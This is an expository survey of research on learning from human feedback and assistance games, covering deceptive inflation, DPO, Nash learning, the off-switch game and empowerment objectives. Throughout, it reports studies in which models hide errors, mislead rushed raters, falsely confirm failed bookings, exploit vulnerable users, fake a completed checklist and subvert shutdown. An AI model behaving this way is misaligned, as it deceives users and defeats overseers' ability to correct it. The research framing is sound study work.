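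In one example, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater reads the log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks the agent either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A trusting rater considers hiding unlikely, so they mistake a hidden failure for a harmless decision not to try, and training teaches the agent to hide its errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log. A suspicious rater takes the missing message to mean the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to print a long report that the rater would rather not read.

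Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and they prove that at least one of them must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best. The argument starts from an identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

On average, the policy that looks best appears more valuable than the truly best policy but is actually less valuable. Compared with the truly best policy, it must therefore have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater sees, and that the truly best policy is not among those that look best. The definitions of overestimate and underestimate don't depend on whether the system intends to deceive anyone.

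### Modelling what the rater believes

A designer who knew the rater's beliefs could take them into account during training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases based on the installation examples. This method found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none.

In the remaining case, the comparisons didn't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two behaviors. A reward function that gives a high reward for suppressing errors can fit every comparison perfectly. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also proved that without this ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This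 is more encouraging than the results on inverse reinforcement learning, where any error in the discount rate could badly distort the inferred reward.

Real people don't assign a probability to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that people judge by features. The apparent value of a result is then

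Σ (believed strength of feature) × (how much the rater likes it)

and the true value uses the real strengths instead. They mention an early experiment in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. A designer who knew what the raters believed could credit their approval to grasping the ball, which the hand had not done.

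Knowing a rater's beliefs is not always enough to infer what the rater wants. Lang and Forré consider a rater who judges code by whether it works, how simple it is, and whether it contains syntax errors or security flaws. If the rater never notices a security flaw, the designer can't learn from the ratings how much the rater minds such flaws, and a reward function that favours them would fit the ratings equally well. One additional example can solve this problem. Suppose the rater scores two working programs with the same flaw, notices it only in the first, and believes the programs are otherwise alike. The difference between the scores is how much the rater minds the flaw, and the designer can use it to correct the second score. The rater can therefore misjudge some programs, but must notice each kind of fault at least some of the time.

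Ratings are a kind of behaviour, so by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem the designer must still learn people's beliefs from another source. Lang and Forré point out that a belief model with "goodness" as its only feature can represent any set of ratings, but the designer would already need to know which results are good to specify it.

For practical use, they suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model. Another version of that model would stand in for the rater. It could be one instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or one from earlier in training that might share the rater's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. Telling a model to think like a person may change what it writes without changing its internal representations.

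### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn reward without moving too far from the original model. For a single question, let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and let π(y) be the probability after training. The goal is to maximise

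Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Some algebra turns the whole expression into

λ log Z − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

where

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities π*(y) add up to 1. The remaining sum is the divergence from π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*. So π* is the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

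r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z

Z is the same for every answer to the question, so it cancels when the reward of one answer is subtracted from that of another. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − λ log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

This expression contains only the probabilities of the two language models. DPO adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is an ordinary prediction task. The quantity λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is called the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. It does not establish whether the finished model has a goal. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO worked at least as well as RLHF with a separate reward model.

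DPO does away with the reward model but still learns the rater's mistakes. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give the polished faulty answer and the plain correct one, and raters prefer the faulty answer 73 per cent of the time. With λ at 1, DPO trains the model to give the faulty answer 73 per cent of the time, which is odds of e to 1. With λ at 0.1, the odds become e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. Lang and colleagues confirm that their theorem on inflation and overjustification also covers DPO. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant technique, but extends most of its analysis of human judgments to DPO and other methods that train directly on preferences.

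### Preferences that go round in a circle

Both RLHF and DPO assume that each answer has a score, and some sets of preferences don't fit any scores. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds preference requires a lead of log 2, or about 0.69. The scores would have to satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = 0.69

r(B) − r(C) = 0.69

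r(C) − r(A) = 0.69

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to about 2.08, so no scores can satisfy all three equations. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

This can happen even when each individual is consistent. If one person ranks the answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

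Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the score with a preference model. It takes two answers and predicts how often people will prefer the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that in a contest between two copies of this policy, neither could do better by switching to another. In the circular example, a policy that always answers A loses to C two-thirds of the time, and always answering B or C fails in the same way. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its contests against every rival. Against A, for example, its winning probability is

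1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/2

where the three terms are for answering A, B and C.

The Nash mixture is also more stable than a single top answer. Munos and colleagues describe a population with three equally common types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent, which produces the same circle. A system that maximises the score will always answer B if the people who prefer A to B become slightly rarer, and always answer A if they become slightly more common. If their share changes by one percentage point, each probability in the Nash mixture changes by at most one point.

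In practice, the algorithm compares an answer from the current model with one from a blend of the current and original models. The reward is the predicted chance that the current model's answer wins, so training still uses a reward even though no answer has a fixed score. Munos and colleagues tested this on summarising text. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) develops another algorithm for finding the equilibrium, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models.

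Nash learning helps when people want different things, but it doesn't correct false beliefs. If the polished faulty answer and the plain correct one are the only options, and people prefer the faulty one 73 per cent of the time, the equilibrium is to give the faulty answer every time.

### Systems that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training affects real raters. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could check the raters' judgments.

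For the question task, the researchers used two reward models to train models. One was specific to the task and trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments. The other was general and trained on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The correlation between this reward and human ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

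They then hired 35 people to judge answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. They paid the raters more for correct judgments and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
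|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a different mix of problems. After training on the task-specific reward, raters did worse than random guessing.

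The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false answers. The programs they wrote became harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for, but still failed on harder inputs. A detector had almost perfectly identified flaws planted deliberately in another model, but it did no better than chance at finding the flaws in these models.

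Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and raters with more time would probably have caught more errors. But rushed judgments don't fully explain the result. The task-specific reward came from evaluators who had no time limit, and optimising for their judgments still produced arguments that misled people who had three minutes.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up, with other language models playing the users. In each round, they collected conversations, picked those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the chatbot to favour the good ones over the bad. The chatbot had already had safety training before the first round. They used about 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

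When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. This is close to the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' example, because users couldn't see the failure. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions users were considering. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds.

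In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users easy to influence and included signs of this in their descriptions. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise and exploit them while behaving properly with the rest. An average over all users could easily hide this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no substantial change either.

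Williams and colleagues simulated the users and accept that some of the feedback was unrealistic, particularly in the setting about harmful actions. Their results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real users give it. The failures also differ between settings. A user who receives a false booking confirmation is wrong about what happened, so a model of the user's beliefs might help. A user who rates encouragement to steal highly may understand the answer, and in that case correcting beliefs about its content would not change the rating.

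*Machine Bullshit* (2025) finds a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of answers received the top rating, a 48 per cent increase. In a marketplace test, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

### Better judgments

One response is to filter the training data. Williams and colleagues had other language models remove conversations that looked harmful. This reduced the problem in some settings but sometimes taught the chatbot subtler manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety examples changed the behaviour less but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

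Another approach replaces a single overall score with specific requirements. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models trained on checklist feedback did better on most benchmarks than models trained with reward models, although one leading reward model produced much better results on a popular test of chatbot answers. The reward models were much better than the checklist method at a standard test of judging answers, but generally worse for training. High accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will train a system well. Models can also exploit checklists, as in an experiment cited by Lang and Forré in which a language model secretly altered a file so that a simulated evaluator would think a checklist was complete.

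Raters can also wait until they know more. A commuter might rate a confident but wrong travel tip highly at breakfast and poorly after arriving late. *RLHS* (2025) approximates this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome of following an AI adviser's recommendation before they rate it. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, advisers trained this way served users better than advisers trained on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. The ratings depend on how good the simulation is, and the researchers expect that consequences that unfold in several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

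Delaying the judgment also brings back the incentive to manipulate the rater, which judging in the present removes. In Williams and colleagues' setting about harmful actions, simulated users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to push them towards it. Hindsight helps if the rater sees what the advice led to, but it can make matters worse if the advice also changes how the rater judges.

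Helping raters while they judge would avoid the wait. Wen and colleagues call for more research on such help, and Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the system about whatever matters to their judgment, such as whether it hid any errors. But raters would need a way to get truthful answers, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. They also mention the simpler option of combining many easily collected ratings based on partial information with fewer ratings that are harder to collect and based on everything that happened. In the programming task, each problem came with an average of 34 tests, so a computer could have done the full check without a rater.

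## Assistance games: acting under uncertainty about goals and errors

A chatbot that learns from ratings can get a good rating by telling a user that a failed booking succeeded, as long as the user believes it. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on what the person wants rather than on their rating, so the false confirmation would earn no reward. But the machine isn't told what the person wants and has to infer it while helping.

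### The game

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward. At each step, the reward is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the situation, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the machine's action. The symbol θ stands for whatever only the person knows about the reward, such as whether the commuter likes the bus. The machine updates its probabilities for θ as it sees what the person does, and both players aim for the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. Some papers call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

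An assistance game keeps a reward function but can leave open the split between what people want and how they go wrong, though many versions fix it. De Peuter and Kaski point out that earlier assistance games gave the machine a full model of how the person acts, except for the reward. Under the assumption that the commuter knew the timetable, such a machine would infer that the commuter likes the bus, just as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would. Leaving the split open requires joint uncertainty, meaning a probability for each combination of a reward and a planner.

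Assistance games also differ from inverse reinforcement learning in that the machine keeps learning while it acts, so it can choose an action partly for what the person's response will reveal.

### Telling the commuter about the train

Suppose an assistant has to buy the commuter a monthly pass for either the bus or the train. The right pass is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0. The assistant considers two hypotheses and gives each a probability of 0.5. Either the commuter likes the bus, or the commuter wants speed but thinks the train isn't running. Both hypotheses predict a bus ride with probability 0.9. After the assistant sees one, the probability that the commuter wants speed is

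(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

A year of bus rides would leave it at 0.5, and either pass would have an expected value of 5.

The assistant could instead tell the commuter that the train is running, at a cost of 1 for the interruption. The hypotheses now make different predictions. A commuter who wants speed will take the train with probability 0.9, and one who likes the bus will take it with probability 0.1. If the commuter takes the train, the probability that they want speed becomes

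(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the commuter takes the bus, the probability that they like it rises to 0.9 in the same way. The assistant will therefore buy the right pass 90 per cent of the time, and the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

Nobody had to give the assistant a rule about sharing information. Telling the commuter is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 4.

That benefit depends on the assistant being unsure. If it had started 90 per cent confident that the commuter wants speed, it could have bought a train pass at once for an expected value of 9. Telling the commuter would then leave the chance of buying the right pass at 90 per cent, because even a bus ride would only make the two hypotheses equally likely. The interruption would therefore just lower the expected value by 1.

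Some hypotheses make the same predictions whatever the assistant does. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, each of the two commuters above has a counterpart with the same beliefs who wants the opposite and always picks the option they think is worst. Suppose the assistant gives each original hypothesis a probability of 0.4 and each counterpart 0.1. If it tells the commuter about the train and then sees them take it, a train pass is right with probability 0.74, so the expected value of telling falls from 8 to 6.4.

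More evidence could raise that probability to 0.8 but no further. A hypothesis and its twin predict the same action in every situation, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1. Asking the commuter wouldn't help, because an answer is also an action, and both hypotheses predict the same one. The designer can set the twins' probability to zero, and most people would think that sensible, but doing so is a normative assumption. Joint uncertainty replaces an assumption about one planner with an assumption about how probable each planner is.

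De Peuter and Kaski tested their advice-giving assistant on two tasks. In one, simulated people planned a day trip from a list of 100 sights. About half of them had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If someone rejected a suggestion, the assistant had to consider that they might dislike the sight or that it might be too far from their route. After 11 interactions, the assistant did significantly better than assistants that assumed everyone had the bias or that nobody did.

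In the other task, simulated managers stocked three products and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. They earned an average reward of 123.7 on their own and 185.5 with advice. A system that watched a manager for ten steps, inferred the reward and the bias, and then took over earned 165.6. A system that already knew the reward when it took over earned 187.6. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to people being able to ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a bad automated decision takes effect. However, the assistant used the same general model of behaviour that generated the simulated people, and the experiments didn't test what happens when that model is wrong.

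### The off-switch game

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants also has a reason to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that could take an action worth U to a person. The person knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

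Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the assistant is about to exchange the commuter's bus pass for a train pass. The exchange is worth 10 if the commuter wants speed and −10 if they like the bus. The commuter now knows that the train is running. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

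| Assistant's confidence that the exchange is right | Act at once | Wait, if the commuter never errs | Wait, if the commuter errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the commuter never makes mistakes, waiting is always better, although its advantage shrinks from 4 to 0.1 as the assistant becomes more confident. If the commuter is wrong one time in ten, an assistant that is more than 90 per cent confident does better by acting without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

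A false belief can make waiting useless. If the commuter still thought the train wasn't running, they would refuse the exchange no matter what they wanted. Waiting would then be worth 0 and acting at once 2, so an assistant that was 60 per cent confident would override them. It would do better to tell them about the train and then wait.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

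Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the person's decisions track the value of the action. The second is the value the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. If lightning operated the switch, π′ would be zero, so the robot would have no reason to leave the switch working.

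A designer who tries to make a robot safe by making it as unsure as possible also makes it less useful. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and help less, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which chance first decides how much the action is worth. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this version unrealistically represents an irrational person as one who minimises their own utility (the flipped twin from the commuter example).

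In their own version, the person reports preferences between options, from which the robot learns the person's utility function before it decides whether to defer. They proved that the robot always stays under the person's supervision if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person values. A standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate doesn't meet this condition.

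Some apparent irrationality comes from how researchers ask for preferences. Suppose a customer-service worker can't say whether a refund that would save the company money is better or worse than one that would follow its returns policy. If forced to pick one, the worker may pick the other the next day. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot will treat such reversals as limited rationality, which weakens its reason to defer to people. They recommend models that allow people to find two options incomparable, but people who compare answers for language models usually have to choose one.

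### When the assistant becomes confident

The shrinking advantage of waiting is the basis of a well-known objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, it learns nothing new from their attempts to correct it, so it has no reason to accept them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the resulting dispute between Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, and Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, CHAI. In its example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it would welcome advice about that but has no reason to listen to objections to the paperclips.

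One reply is that a machine that has learned people's preferences correctly doesn't need correcting. If the commuter wants speed, an assistant that assigns 99 per cent probability to that preference will rarely do harm by buying the train pass. But many critics hoped that deference would protect people when the learning went wrong. If the true reward is not among the machine's hypotheses, or its model of human error is mistaken, it can assign high probability to a false reward. It might then treat the commuter's protest that they like the bus as further evidence that they are confused about the train.

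Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly can still be unaware of a fact that makes its plan disastrous. The person may know that fact, so the off switch remains useful, and the robot has a reason to defer even without doubt about the person's values. That reason weakens as the robot learns more about the world. They also acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide.

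Uncertainty that never disappears is not enough to solve the problem, because the assistant defers when it expects to learn something from the person's decision. No decision can distinguish a hypothesis from its flipped twin, so the lasting uncertainty between them gives the assistant no reason to wait. Preferences that change over time are more useful, because they give the assistant something new to learn.

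Benavoli and colleagues propose a rule for shutdown that doesn't rely on the robot being unsure. They give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so the robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. They cite an experiment in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They say this kind of priority is hard to learn from preference data, so designers would probably have to specify it.

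### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about 20 possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400. It takes place in a version of the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block and more than 20,000 possible actions. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the structure closer to the plan and loses 1 if it takes it further away. The assistant needs to know little about the plan to help dig a foundation, but a lot to add decorations.

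A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In one attempted fix, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

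AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One network estimates which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, how good the current situation is, and which actions look promising. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these estimates to plan. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of the standard algorithm.

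Training the assistant also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses from a visible blueprint, with an expert helping in half of the sessions. They compared eight models of human behaviour. Two planned for maximum reward, three used behaviour cloning, and three used piKL, which favours high-reward actions but stays close to what a behaviour-cloned model would do. The table compares four of the models with real players.

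| Model | Error in predicting people working alone (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Cloning, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models worked faster than people and predicted them badly. The clones predicted people well but worked too slowly, probably because their errors compounded. The piKL models came close to people on both measures, and the researchers used the one in the table to train the final assistant.

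When working with that model, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house, compared with about 3 per cent for an assistant trained by imitation. The simulated person placed or removed 179 blocks with AssistanceZero's help and 245 alone. This comparison favours AssistanceZero, which had practised with the same simulated person, so the test with real players is more informative. The players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others. The researchers didn't compare it with an assistant trained by full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

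AssistanceZero treats the goal as uncertain, but it trains against one chosen model of how people pursue goals. That model takes earlier moves into account, so it can represent a mixture of skill levels. The people who supplied its training data could see the blueprint, so the data included slips and inefficient building but no mistaken beliefs about the plan. Slips and inefficiency are different from the error of a commuter who has a false belief about the train.

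For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating messages as actions and having a language model play the user. Another model would be given the user's task and judge whether the chatbot completed it, so the chatbot would get no reward for fooling the simulated user. Here too, the reward depends on the goal being known during training, which is easy when a program generates the goal.

### Learning each other's signals

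People act differently when they know that someone is trying to help them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows why this matters with an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already in place, and each will add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top.

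Suppose the person wants the first shape, so they place a block at the side, but the robot initially gives that shape a probability of only 0.2. Someone working alone on the second shape could start with either block. If the robot assumes that the person is acting as if alone, its probability for the first shape rises to

(2 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.33

The robot still assigns the second shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and spoils the structure. No move by the person could have prevented this. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial probability is below one-third, however rational it assumes the person to be.

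The robot does better if it assumes that the person anticipates its response. A person who wanted the second shape would place their block on top, because the robot would then correctly place its own at the side. Only someone who wants the first shape has a good reason to start at the side, so the robot can treat that move as a clear signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They call the robot corrigible, meaning open to correction, because one move can overcome any initial belief it has about which shape the person wants.

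Their test used this small example and an idealised person. A real person who wants the second shape might place the side block first without thinking about the robot, and the robot would take this as a signal for the first shape. Treating someone's actions as signals means making another assumption about their planner.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a person and an assistant could develop such signals over many rounds. Each round has its own preference, which only the person sees. The person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of strategies, too many to check them all.

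They give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for this repeated game. Over time, the algorithms' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which most specialists think is false.

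The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too. It also assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. For example, a commuter's assistant would have to observe how good the journey really was, not just the commuter's rating of it. The guarantee covers preferences that change between rounds, but not preferences that change in response to what the players do.

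### Helping without inferring goals

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoid inferring goals altogether. Their assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, which is the influence that the person's actions have on what happens later. For example, it might move an obstacle out of someone's way without knowing where they are going. The measure is mutual information, the average over actions a and later situations s⁺ of

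log₂ [P(s⁺ | a) / P(s⁺)]

This quantity is zero if the person's action makes no difference to the outcome. It is one bit if the person is equally likely to choose either of two actions and each leads to a different outcome. Myers and colleagues calculate it using the actions the person actually tends to take, and call it effective empowerment. Training still uses a reward signal, which is an estimate of effective empowerment.

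The objective doesn't distinguish between the two commuters. If we count only the choice of route, a commuter who takes the bus 90 per cent of the time has an effective empowerment of about 0.47 bits. If the misinformed commuter learns about the train and takes it 90 per cent of the time, the figure is still 0.47. The assistant therefore gains nothing by correcting the false belief. It would score highest if the commuter took the bus and the train equally often.

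Myers and colleagues proved that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward if the person is noisily rational and can eventually reach every situation, and if the calculation extends far enough into the future. The average is taken over possible rewards spread evenly across all situations, so we can infer little from the guarantee about a particular person with one unusual goal. The method also requires observing the person's actions.

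They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which players pass ingredients and dishes around a kitchen. The table gives the average scores in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in all three layouts. But in Cramped Room, reward inference scored far below an assistant that acted at random, and in the other two layouts it scored about the same. Beating such a weak version of reward inference doesn't show that inferring rewards is a bad approach. The tests also used a behaviour-cloned model in place of a real person.

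Myers and colleagues also warn that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from becoming parents.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that did involve people, trained coding assistants to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer. During training, a language model estimated how probable each continuation of a program was, and the assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. It would write routine lines and stop where the program could go in several directions.

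In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. They accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 per cent of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Sixty-one per cent found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference was not statistically significant. Its suggestions were about half as long and less frequent, so some programmers may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. Ellis and colleagues tested only competition programming problems.

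Empowering one person can also take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. They trained assistants to increase one simulated person's empowerment in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of these worlds.

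Influence can also be useless to the person who has it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant can prefer an interface with wide influence over irrelevant details to one that lets people achieve every goal they might have. A choice between bus and train gives the commuter at most one bit of influence. A panel with a thousand settings for the lights at the bus stop could give almost ten, so the assistant would install the panel even if it meant losing the train.

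An alternative is to measure, for each goal people might have, how likely they would be to achieve it if they pursued it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses this approach to build an objective for whole populations, without trying to learn anyone's current goal. Unlike effective empowerment, this measure can reflect a false belief. If the misinformed commuter wanted a fast journey, their chance of getting one would rise from 0.1 to 0.9 when they learned that the train is running. But to calculate these probabilities, the assistant needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal. For the commuter, that model would have to include the false belief about the train.

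## Can these systems do better than the people they learn from?

Christiano pointed out that a perfect model of a person only lets a machine do what that person would do. People who favour inferring rewards argue that any system with no goal separate from its teacher's behaviour or ratings inherits the teacher's limits, whereas a machine that knew what the teacher wanted could plan for it better than the teacher does. Others reply that these limits are less strict than they seem, or that designers can raise them.

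The limit differs between designs. The table takes a weak chess player as the human.

| Design | What sets the limit | With a weak chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The demonstrator's skill | Plays weak chess |
| Approval | The agent's search or the overseer's judgment, whichever is weaker | Plays only the strong moves that the weak player can see the point of |
| Outcome judgments | The human's ability to recognise a good result | Can become much stronger than the player, who can tell who won |
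| Reward inference and assistance games | The accuracy of the inferred reward and the machine's own planning | Infers that the player wants to win and looks for better moves |

An agent trained on an overseer's approval learns a good move only if it finds the move and the overseer recognizes that it is good, so MONA might never learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. An agent trained on results can improve almost without limit in chess, because the rules determine who won. It can improve less where raters overlook faults, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. An agent that infers a reward from a teacher isn't limited by the teacher's skill, but only if the inferred reward is right. AssistanceZero did better than an imitation-trained assistant in a game where the researchers knew the goals during training.

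### Imitators that beat their teachers

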